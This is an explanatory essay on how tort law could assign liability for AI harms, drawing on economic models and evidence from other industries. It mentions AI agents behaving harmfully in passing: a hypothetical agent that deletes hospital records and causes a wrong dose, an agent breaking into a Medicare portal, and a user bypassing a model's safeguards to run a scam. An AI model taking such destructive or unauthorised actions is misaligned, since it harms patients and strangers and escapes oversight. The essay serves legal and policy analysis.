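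Weil also describes a harm that no claimant could trace to its original source. Suppose Meta releases a model for free, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI feels pressure to hurry, and a rushed OpenAI model then hurts someone. The victim might sue OpenAI, but Meta would owe nothing, even though its release led to the rush.

### Is a lost job a harm that developers should pay for?

Economists usually reserve the word externality for something like smoke, which damages things people value. When a cheaper competitor takes a worker's customers, the worker's loss is mostly somebody else's gain. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and could earn $60 for the same hours in other work. An AI system then does the job for $30. The translator loses $40, the customer saves $70, and together they are $30 better off. If the law charged the developer $40 per document, the price would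 rise to about $70. Someone willing to pay $50 would then go without a translation that costs only $30 to make.

The common law took a similar position in 1410, when two English schoolmasters lost a suit against a rival who had opened a school in Gloucester and forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence to 12.

The example assumes that the translator quickly finds the $60 job. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy in which society can help only a limited number of displaced workers through the transition at once. In this model, displacing one more worker at the peak costs 2.51 years of average earnings, of which the worker bears 1.22 years and others competing for the same help bear 1.29. The 1.29 years are a real externality, because they come from congestion and nobody receives them as a gain. But doubling the capacity to help displaced workers cuts this externality to 0.31 years,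 so expanding that capacity might work better than charging developers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that layoffs hurt employers too, because workers are also customers. With their illustrative numbers, replacing a worker who earns $100 saves a firm $70 but removes $35 of spending from its industry. If ten equal firms share the industry, the firm that replaces the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. With many competitors, firms in this example automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their gains in the industry. Firms still automate too much if owners spend some, but the model covers only one industry, and money no longer spent there may create jobs elsewhere.

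Faivre and Cen agree that replacing labour is not in itself an externality, but they point to its effects on public budgets, since governments lose payroll taxes just as more people need support. They treat artists and writers separately, because developers trained models on their work without paying and now sell a substitute for it. I find this the most persuasive case for making developers pay, since they used work that belonged to the people they now compete with.

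Even where the spillovers are real, lawsuits are a poor way to make developers pay for them. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. To sue a developer, a former employee would have to show that Block would have kept the job without that developer's model. Other job seekers who then faced more competition for work would have an even weaker claim. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore propose a tax on automation instead.

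### When several models could have caused one injury

Courts have sometimes compensated victims who could not identify who had hurt them. The best-known example involves DES, a drug taken by pregnant women that harmed some of their daughters years later. Hundreds of companies had made chemically identical pills, and few daughters could discover whose pills their mothers had taken, as Page (2019) recounts in *Write This Down*. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills the mother took.

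Suppose a small company uses an agent to manage a hospital's medication records. The agent switches between models from developers A, B and C, which handle 45%, 35% and 20% of its requests. It deletes some records, a patient receives the wrong dose, and a jury sets her damages at $10 million. The company has no money and kept no log of which model was running. All three developers were careless.

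Under the ordinary rule, the patient must show a likelihood above 50% that one particular developer caused her injury. None of the three reaches that level, so she gets nothing. Now suppose that experts rerun the task many times and conclude that the chance is 10% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, before the tests | $0 | $0 | $0 |
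| Market share | $4.5 million | $3.5 million | $2 million |
| Ordinary rule, after the tests | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| In proportion to probability | $1 million | $6 million | $3 million |

Market-share liability compensates the patient but weakens each developer's reason to improve its own model. If A prevents an accident that its model would have caused, A saves only 45% of the damages, and B and C save the rest. In effect, A's share paid (s) is 0.45 and C's is 0.2. In the worked example from the first section, A and C would spend about $110 million and $69 million on safety, which is less than the ideal $150 million but still far better than zero.

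Lior thinks the doctrine suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their models are similar. But she acknowledges that courts have rarely applied it beyond DES, largely because other products are not interchangeable. AI models are not interchangeable either, since developers choose different safeguards. The closest match to DES might be several companies hosting identical copies of one free model, but then the victim would already know who developed the model and would only need to find out which company hosted it.

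Proportional damages avoid this weakness. If the estimates are accurate, each developer expects to pay exactly for the risk that its own model creates, so s is 1. Some American states use a version of this idea to compensate patients for a lost chance of survival after a late diagnosis. In 2006 Britain's highest court ruled that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos each owed damages in proportion to the risk they had created, but within three months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue. With AI, the practical difficulty is estimating figures such as the 10%, 60% and 30%. Rerunning an agent's task may not reproduce the original conditions, and the developers may have retired the models by the time of the trial.

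*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land. Each contributor would pay a share unless it could prove that it owed less. In the hospital case, this would give A a strong reason to produce whatever evidence it had.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean water or safe streets. A government can sue to end it and make the defendant pay for the repair, without proving who hurt each individual. This makes nuisance claims attractive for harms with many victims and mixed causes. American states, cities and counties brought them against companies that made and sold opioids, and the wider litigation produced settlements of more than $50 billion. But judges often rejected the theory when they ruled on it. In 2021, Oklahoma's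 supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of a lawful product.

Climate lawsuits have been less successful. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the Clean Air Act displaced federal nuisance claims over power stations' emissions. Cities and states then sued oil companies under state law, but none had won damages at trial by the end of 2025.

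Two states have now applied this theory to AI. Florida's complaint asks the court to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance", in the words of the Florida Attorney General's Office, and also claims negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). Florida's case concerns a product that millions of people chose to use, so it faces much the same objection as the opioid cases. California's case looks stronger here because the alleged harm comes from the company's own experiments, which makes it more like factory pollution than harm from a product in customers' hands. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

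Nuisance law would do little to help the hospital patient, because one wrong dose does not interfere with a public right. If similar agents had corrupted records at fifty hospitals, a state could ask a court to make A, B and C pay for securing them all, though the court would still need a way to divide the cost among the three.

### Would better records help?

In the hospital case, a single line in a log would have identified the model. Yao proposes that the company controlling an agent's logging should keep tamper-evident records of its instructions, actions and permissions. If the records are missing, a court could assume they would have counted against that company, or require it to prove it wasn't responsible. In the first section's example, one victim in five recovered half of their losses, so s was 0.1. If records let three victims in five recover half of their losses, s would be 0.3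 and safety spending would rise from $35 million to about $90 million.

Logs are least useful for tracing harms from models that anyone can download. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can record who asked for what. But once it publishes the model's weights, an attacker can run a copy privately, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release.

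Provenance records are marks in an image, recording or video that identify the system that made it. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to embed them. They could help in a case like the Rubio impersonation if the fraudster used a compliant service and left the mark in place. A careful criminal would use another service or remove the mark, and the mark does not identify the person who used the system. The marks would not help with power bills or lost jobs, where the difficulty is separating one cause from many.

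Incident reports matter most when victims do not know that anything has happened to them, as with the Medicare break-in. Yao notes that another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state does not necessarily pass the details to victims.

Records can also be used as evidence against the company that keeps them. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, because a memo about a danger can later show that they knew of it. Holding missing logs against a developer would reduce this incentive to avoid keeping records, but only for the events it has to log. It would do less to encourage safety research, since a court cannot easily penalise a company for failing to run an experiment that nobody knew it could have run.

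## Would strict liability make developers spend more on safety?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. They would still have to trace the harm to a model and show that the law covers their loss, so strict liability would do little about frauds whose source nobody can identify. For other harms, it could matter a good deal. If it doubled the number of victims who could win, a developer that had expected to pay for 10% of the harm would expect to pay for 20%. In the worked example, its safety spending would rise from about $35 million to about $69 million.

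The economic case for strict liability depends more on its effect on decisions that courts do not examine in a negligence case, such as whether to release a model at all, than on making lawsuits easier.

### How the two rules affect a developer

The standard analysis is the economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It starts with accidents that only the injurer can prevent, and assumes that courts know the right amount of care and notice when anyone takes less. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the right amount of care owes nothing, while one who takes less pays for the accidents that follow. Injurers therefore take the right amount because it is cheaper. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every accident and so weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent, which leads to the same amount of care.

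Only strict liability also corrects the amount of activity, because it makes even careful drivers expect to pay for the risk that each extra trip creates. Businesses respond by raising prices. For example, taxi firms that have to compensate injured pedestrians charge higher fares, so fewer people take taxis.

The developer in the worked example faces a possible $10 billion accident, and $150 million is the best amount for it to spend on safety. The table assumes that it would pay in full whenever a court held it liable.

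| Rule | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, court requires $150 million of care | $150 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $150 million |
| Negligence, court requires $60 million of care | $60 million | 3% | $301 million | $60 million |
| Strict liability | $150 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $200 million |

If the court sets the right standard of care, negligence and strict liability both lead the developer to spend $150 million on safety. But under negligence, third parties bear the remaining $50 million of expected harm. Suppose the release would earn the developer $180 million before these costs and benefit nobody else. The developer would release the model under negligence, at an expected net loss to society of $20 million, but would hold it back under strict liability.

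The middle row shows what happens if the court knows only the industry's usual precautions, which cost $60 million. The developer takes only those precautions. Strict liability would still lead it to spend $150 million, because the court would not have to work out the right amount.

Strict liability does not always lead to more care than negligence, however. Suppose the developer expects to pay only half of any damages. Under strict liability, it spends $115 million on safety. Under a negligence standard accurately set at $150 million, it can spend that amount and owe nothing, or spend $115 million and expect to pay another $50 million in damages. Meeting the standard is cheaper, so negligence produces more safety spending. But if victims won less often because they had to prove carelessness, and this cut the developer's expected share of damages from half to a quarter, the developer would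 ignore the standard and spend about $80 million, less than under strict liability.

### Choices that courts rarely examine

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests and safety training before releasing a model, and a user then bypasses the safeguards to run a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Preventing the scam may have required delaying the release, but he expects courts not to consider whether OpenAI should have waited.

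Shavell explains that courts leave activity out of the standard of care because they would otherwise have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. For AI, a judge would have to weigh a model's value to millions of users against its risks, and compare releasing it now with releasing it six months later. Even if courts limited what each company produced, too many companies would still enter the industry. Shavell credits this point to A. Mitchell Polinsky, whose *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting* appeared the same year.

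The same reasoning applies to anything else that courts leave out of the standard. Shavell's example is research into safety technology. If courts look only at whether a company used existing precautions, the company has too little reason to invent better ones. This gap probably matters more for AI than for cars, since nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe. Strict liability would reward a developer for research that reduced the damages it owed. Weil concedes that developers would still do too little of this research, because their rivals benefit from the results without paying, and he suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage more.

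A model of an AI race illustrates the danger of requiring more care without limiting activity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three laboratories that devote half of their computing power to making models more capable and 5% to safety. They face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, the laboratories respond by putting the other 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Combining the same safety share with a common limit on capability research would cut the risk to 4%. The numbers are illustrative, and the model exaggerates the increase in capability research because its laboratories lose nothing by taking computing power away from their customers.

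### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Weil wants American courts to treat developing frontier AI (the most capable models) as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable, as people already are for blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts generally require such an activity to be uncommon and to remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care.

AI seems not to meet the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But only a few companies train frontier models, so the answer depends on whether a court considers training or use. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement. A dangerous activity does not become safer when more people take it up, and the total harm usually grows.

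Critics also reject the comparison with dynamite and tigers. Dynamite and tigers have killed people, so everyone agrees they are dangerous, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 don't settle that disagreement. The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards, so the incident may show only what happens without reasonable care.

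Shavell's explanation of strict liability gives the comparison better support. He observes that courts tend to impose it when the injurer does something distinctive and risky while the victims are going about ordinary life. Running experimental agents with internet access is distinctive and keeping a public website is ordinary, so it makes more sense to limit the experiments than the websites.

Strict liability would make a company pay even when it took every known precaution. Some critics think this is unfair, particularly because no developer can guarantee how a model will behave. But if the developer doesn't pay, the loss often falls on a stranger who had no say in the deployment and earned nothing from it. A compromise would keep the negligence rule but require the developer to prove that it was careful. This would help victims who lack access to the company's information, but the developer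 could still deploy as many models as it liked, as long as it did so carefully.

The political odds of strict liability are poor but improving. Even the European Commission, often accused of overregulating, based its AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, on fault. Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI directly, while Weil wants it at the centre of AI policy. He writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections come from people who doubt either that AI could be catastrophic or that his proposals could pass. Since then, Trahan's draft bill and Ohm's Senate testimony have brought the idea to Congress.

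Weil also helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island, Senate Bill 358. Victims would have to prove that the AI system did something for which a person would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The original developer would then pay, even if it had been careful. If a claim depends on state of mind, the court would presume that the system had whatever intention the court would infer from a person behaving the same way. That would remove an obstacle for victims of hacking by AI agents.

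### Deployers, victims and benefits to the public

If the developer always paid for the harm, deployers and users would have less reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general principle that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rule does not hold liable will invest too little in preventing it. The Rhode Island bill partly meets this objection, because the developer's strict liability would not apply if the deployer could have foreseen what the system did. For example, a company that gave an agent its bank passwords and no spending limit could not easily claim that the resulting payments were unforeseeable.

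Victims can also prevent some accidents. Shavell shows that strict liability works better when careless victims lose their claims, a defence known as contributory negligence. Under that rule, an agency that ignored a known flaw in its website would risk bearing the losses from a break-in, so it would have a reason to fix the flaw. He also proves that no liability rule based on the losses and the care taken can give both sides ideal incentives, because each side would choose the right amount of activity only if it bore the whole loss. Strict liability is the better compromise when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's.

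The benefits that a developer cannot charge for, discussed in the first section, are an argument against strict liability in particular. If the model that would earn $180 million also brought the public $100 million of such benefits, holding it back would cost society $80 million. Negligence would give a better result, because strangers would bear $50 million of the expected cost and the developer would release the model.

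Weil replies that AI would remain profitable enough to attract investment, but this does not cover cases such as freely published medical research. There, a subsidy would be fairer than excusing the developer from damages, since the people hurt by an accident may gain nothing from the research.

### Passing the cost to deployers

Developers could respond to liability by raising their prices. In Shavell's taxi example, strict liability works partly by raising fares, which discourages trips that are not worth the risk. In AI, though, the customer is often another company that can also make the product safer.

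*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. These could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, which loses the agencies money and damages their reputations. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the provider, decides whether to do more training itself, and competes for customers. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

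At first, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it may invest less than would be best for the industry, because each agency negotiates separately and keeps part of the gain. Suppose the provider has half of the bargaining power, the fees are flat subscriptions, and quadrupling the provider's safety data only doubles the data's value to the agencies. When the agencies also train the model, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies fill the gap themselves, so their chatbots are no less safe, but each agency pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

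Tsoy's appendix then makes the provider liable too. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety investment does not change. The provider adds the expected damages to its fees, and both sides earn the same profits as before. This resembles Coase's cattle-raiser, who made the same choice whoever had to pay. The result requires total liability to stay the same. It also assumes that the two sides bargain over the agencies' safety training as well as the fee, which in this case rises with use.

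New liability changes investment, and can either raise or lower it. The incentive to invest depends on the accident costs that more training could remove, multiplied by the room for profit after unavoidable costs. Suppose customers would pay at most $1 for a unit, unavoidable costs leave 60 cents of room for profit, and training could remove up to 2 cents of accident costs. Multiplying the two amounts gives 60 × 2 = 120.

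- If new liability adds 2 cents that training could remove and 3 cents that it could not, the product rises to 57 × 4 = 228, and firms invest more in safety.
- If it adds 0.2 cents that training could remove and 10 cents that it could not, the product falls to 50 × 2.2 = 110, and they invest less.

In the break-ins of 2026, strangers bore the losses and no deployer was paying, so making developers liable would mostly create new liability. It would also create new liability where a deployer is legally responsible but too poor to pay. If the deployer is a bank that can pay, moving its liability to its AI supplier would probably change little except the price the supplier charges. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, so it cannot predict how developers would respond to liability for catastrophes.

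Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum safety standard can make a product less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general model, a specialist company adapts it, and the two share the revenue. In one example, the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 units of safety, and the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires only the specialist to meet a standard, set at 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist will do all the work to comply. The product then reaches only 0.49. Requiring the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1 doubles its safety compared with no standard. It also leaves both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

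Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simpler cost assumptions and not directly modelling competition or bargaining. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the specialist adds the same 0.25 units however safe the original model is, so without a standard a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The standard removes that penalty. Tsoy's agencies aim for a certain total level of safety and fill any gap themselves, so a standard below that level changes nothing. The timing of negotiations also matters. Laufer and colleagues' companies agree on their shares before the developer invests, whereas Tsoy's provider negotiates afterwards and earns a lower fee if it has left more of the work to the agencies.

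Neither set of results about standards is directly about damages. But a negligence rule that applied only to deployers would resemble the standard that backfires, because a developer could leave its customers to take the required care. Under strict liability, a company remains responsible for harm no matter how much care it takes.

### When rivals are racing

In the first section's example, a fully liable developer spent $115 million on safety, short of the ideal $150 million, because each million spent on testing also cost it a million in sales. Holding every company fully liable would still raise spending across the industry, since a company in such a race would spend nothing if it expected to pay for only 10% of the harm. But spending would stay below the ideal, because each company could still win sales from its rivals by testing a little less. Damages would have to be twice the harm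 to raise spending to $150 million. Weil supports punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, but to deter harms too large for any company to pay for.

Gan's model suggests a similar answer for much larger risks. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each counts only the danger to its own business, although a catastrophe would destroy all three. If each counted the full danger that its research posed to all three, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. A common limit on capability research would cut it to 6%. The limit reduces the risk more because, without it, each laboratory can still improve its chances of winning the prize by arriving earlier. If the risk starts at 25%, the figures are about 8% and 4%.

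Gan does not explicitly model liability. Real damages could have a stronger effect because they would also cover harm to the public, which the laboratories in the model ignore, or a weaker one because a company destroyed by its own catastrophe could not pay them.

The model also shows why a rule needs to bind every competitor. If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, its two rivals only cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. Strict liability in one country could have a similarly limited effect. Weil notes that foreign developers would still be liable for harm they caused there, but that courts would struggle to collect from a company with few assets in the country.

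Experimental evidence suggests that raising penalties may not reduce unsafe development in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps forward, compared with 1 step for safe development, and paid more. It also raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose unsafe development about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

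Players could suffer setbacks only if they won or tied, so those who were behind had little to lose by taking more risk. A developer can be liable for an accident whether it is ahead or behind, so liability should deter companies that are behind more than setbacks deterred the players who were behind. Still, a company close to failure may care little about damages it could never pay.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a liability rule to make rivals care about each other's safety. If one frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from factors like computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman based the idea on American state funds through which insurers cover a failed competitor's unpaid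 claims.

If the developer in the worked example could pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion harm, it would spend about $69 million on safety and face a 2.5% chance of an accident. Friedman's rule would not change what the developer expected to pay, but its rivals would now face an expected bill of $200 million for the remaining $8 billion. If they persuaded it to spend $150 million on safety, their expected bill would fall to $40 million, while the developer would be only about $40 million worse off. The rivals could cover that loss and still gain. Coase thought such bargains were difficult when a harm affects many strangers, but a handful of frontier companies could find each other easily.

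Developers would still need to know how safe their rivals were, and companies have good commercial reasons to hide that. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, share safety tools and perhaps insure one another, and suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove any legal doubt. The formula for dividing the bill is a weaker part of the plan. If each company's share depended only on its size and revenue, a company that doubled its safety spending would owe just as much for its rivals' accidents as before.

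Sharing the bill could also create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because others bear part of the loss. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the responsible company exhaust its own assets before the other companies pay anything. He concedes that this could destroy a company whose expertise was helping to make AI safer, and considers a fixed threshold instead. In either case, the other companies would pay only after a court had held the responsible company liable. If victims rarely win such cases, companies have little reason to watch each other.

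## Did liability make other industries safer?

In economic models, companies spend more on safety when they have to pay for more of the harm they cause. Evidence from other industries partly supports this. Toxic spills and workplace deaths seem to have fallen where companies paid for them. But small aircraft had fewer accidents after Congress reduced their makers' liability, and some companies responded to lawsuits by leaving a market.

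Researchers rarely know what a company spends on safety, so most compare accidents under different legal rules. They then have to show that the rules caused the difference.

### Toxic spills and workplace deaths

The most direct comparison of strict liability with negligence comes from pollution. Superfund makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up America's most contaminated sites, and states have their own laws for the less serious ones. Under these state laws, 27 states held polluters strictly liable in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The rest relied on negligence.

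*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared injuries from chemical spills across US states from 1987 to 1995. It found that strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries, after allowing for lasting differences between states and modelling each state's decision to adopt it. Modelling that decision mattered because states with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability. Without either adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states, and they still had about 40% more after allowing only for lasting differences.

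I would treat this estimate with caution because its direction changes with the statistical method. The economists predicted which states would adopt strict liability partly from past spills and injuries, which probably also help predict future injuries directly. When they looked only at states with strict liability, they found a slower improvement, of roughly 10% over five years. I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

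Strict liability may also have changed who did the dangerous work. In strict-liability states, having 1% more small factories was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large factories made no difference. In negligence states, having more large factories was associated with more injuries. Large companies under strict liability may have passed risky work to small ones with few assets to lose. In a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Austin and Alberini (2001) added that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so existing small firms may have specialised in riskier processes.

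Workers' compensation is a different kind of liability. It pays injured employees without proof of fault, and in return they usually cannot sue their employer. Employers pay for it through insurance, and those with high accident rates pay higher premiums, according to the economics website Econlib. More generous benefits could make workers less careful, because they lose less money if they are injured. Higher benefits also raise premiums, which should make employers more careful.

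Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, found that the effect on employers was at least as strong. Using American data on wages and workplace deaths from the early 1980s, they estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. However, they had to infer this from data on a country where most workers were covered. Places with generous benefits may also differ in other ways that affect safety.

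### Pilots and doctors

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) treats the act as an unusually good opportunity to study how accident victims respond to liability, because the manufacturers had designed these planes decades earlier and could do little to change them. Any sudden change in the accident rate therefore probably came from the owners and pilots, who could no longer sue.

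Accidents fell by about 11% among the planes that lost coverage, relative to what the economists would otherwise have expected. In the published version of the paper, the estimate was 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok. The 2008 paper includes several checks:

- Planes that reached the age of 18 in the years after the law passed also had about 11.5% fewer accidents once they lost coverage.
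- When the economists pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no reduction.
- A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a reduction of about 15%, but this was not statistically significant.

Pilots seem to have flown less and more carefully after the law. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds from a low starting point. Precautions such as inspections were harder to study, because the economists had records only for planes that had crashed, and careful pilots presumably crash less often. So they looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which can affect careful and careless pilots alike. Among these, recent inspections became 14.5% more common after the law.

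This is evidence of moral hazard among the people liability protects. The study held the design of the planes constant, so it does not show that manufacturers' liability was useless. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against generalising, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information. Someone using a chatbot for medical advice has much less.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by discouraging the sale of new planes. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) concludes that this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, and some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which were even more dangerous. High interest rates in the early 1980s and a large supply of used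 planes probably also reduced sales. A similar problem could arise with AI if liability made the newest models expensive and companies kept using older, less safe ones.

In medicine, the concern is that liability raises spending without improving safety. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals. Their family members can, and so can any patient whom the military health system sends to a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups, and also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care. Hospital spending in the study was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to them. Much of the difference seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care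 Costs*.

Frakes and Gruber describe this evidence as suggestive. Active-duty patients are mostly young and fit, so a small increase in serious errors would be hard to detect. Military doctors also answer to their superiors, which gives them a reason to be careful even when nobody can sue.

An AI developer could respond to liability as the doctors did, by paying for tests that would help it in court but do little to make its model safer. This is more likely under negligence, the rule in most malpractice cases, than under strict liability, where test reports would not excuse the developer.

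### Better products, or none

Liability can also affect which products companies develop. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that American manufacturers with low to moderate liability costs tended to produce more product innovations, while those with very high costs produced fewer. It estimated that, at the average level, liability raised research spending relative to the size of the business by 15%. One explanation is that companies pay for research into safer designs when unsafe ones are expensive. But the study compared firms with one another, and a firm that does a lot of research may attract more lawsuits because its products are new.

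Medical implants show how liability can drive companies out of a market. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons noticed its implants breaking up inside patients, and in 1990 the company filed for bankruptcy. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and had received a few thousand dollars in total revenue from them. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses took part in 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

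DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. One company that needed polyester approached more than 15 manufacturers in the United States and Europe. The best response it got was a few offers of samples for testing, according to the Associated Press' *Medical Implant Makers Warn of Cut Off in Supplies*.

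Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had led to mass lawsuits, to see what happened to implants that had not caused the problem. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the decline was partly due to the shortage of materials and not just to a loss of confidence in implants.

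In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the medical implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the harm from any injuries those devices would have caused.

They say the same thing could happen in AI, because many of the companies building on a general technology are small and could go bankrupt after an accident. If a start-up's medical chatbot injured patients and the start-up went bankrupt, the patients would probably sue the developer of the underlying model. Developers might then refuse to supply medical start-ups, or demand proof of insurance, as some material suppliers did.

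But an AI developer differs from DuPont in two ways. It could earn substantial revenue from medical customers, so it would have more to lose by leaving the market. It also has much more influence over the final product, because the model largely determines what a chatbot tells a patient, whereas DuPont sold a general material and left the medical judgments to the implant makers. Liability could therefore lead the developer to make its model safer. Withdrawal would be the right response if a product's risks outweighed its benefits, but suppliers of implant materials abandoned many useful products because of the cost of fighting claims, including claims that failed.

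Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which typically took about seven years, it was about 40% less likely to introduce a new product in the category at issue. Its competitors also introduced fewer products in that category. The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did.

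The companies did not patent less during the lawsuits, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Reports of problems with a company's devices were less likely to involve death or injury if the device was introduced during the lawsuits, and even less likely if it was introduced afterwards. Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate accident rates. Doctors may also have avoided using the new devices on the sickest patients.

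The delay in new products may have had a legal cause, since a company that redesigns a product during a lawsuit risks giving the other side evidence that the original was defective. Some lawyers advise caution for that reason. AI developers update their models far more often than implant makers redesign hip joints. If courts treated each safety update as an admission that the earlier version was defective, developers could have a reason to postpone improvements until a case ended.

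### Do the conditions for success hold for AI?

Evidence from other industries suggests that liability improves safety most when four conditions hold: the company can pay, accidents are frequent and visible enough for others to count, the company's costs depend on its own safety record, and victims can do little to protect themselves. The table compares three kinds of AI harm on these conditions.

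| Condition | Agents breaking into strangers' systems | Chatbots harming their users | A single catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can pay | Yes, for a large developer | Usually, for a large developer | Probably not in full |
| Others can count the accidents | Often only if the developer discloses them | Partly, but the causes are disputed | No, because there is no record to count |
| Costs follow the company's own record | Only if victims make claims | Partly, through lawsuits and settlements | No |
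| Victims can do little to protect themselves | Partly | More true of children than of adults | Yes |

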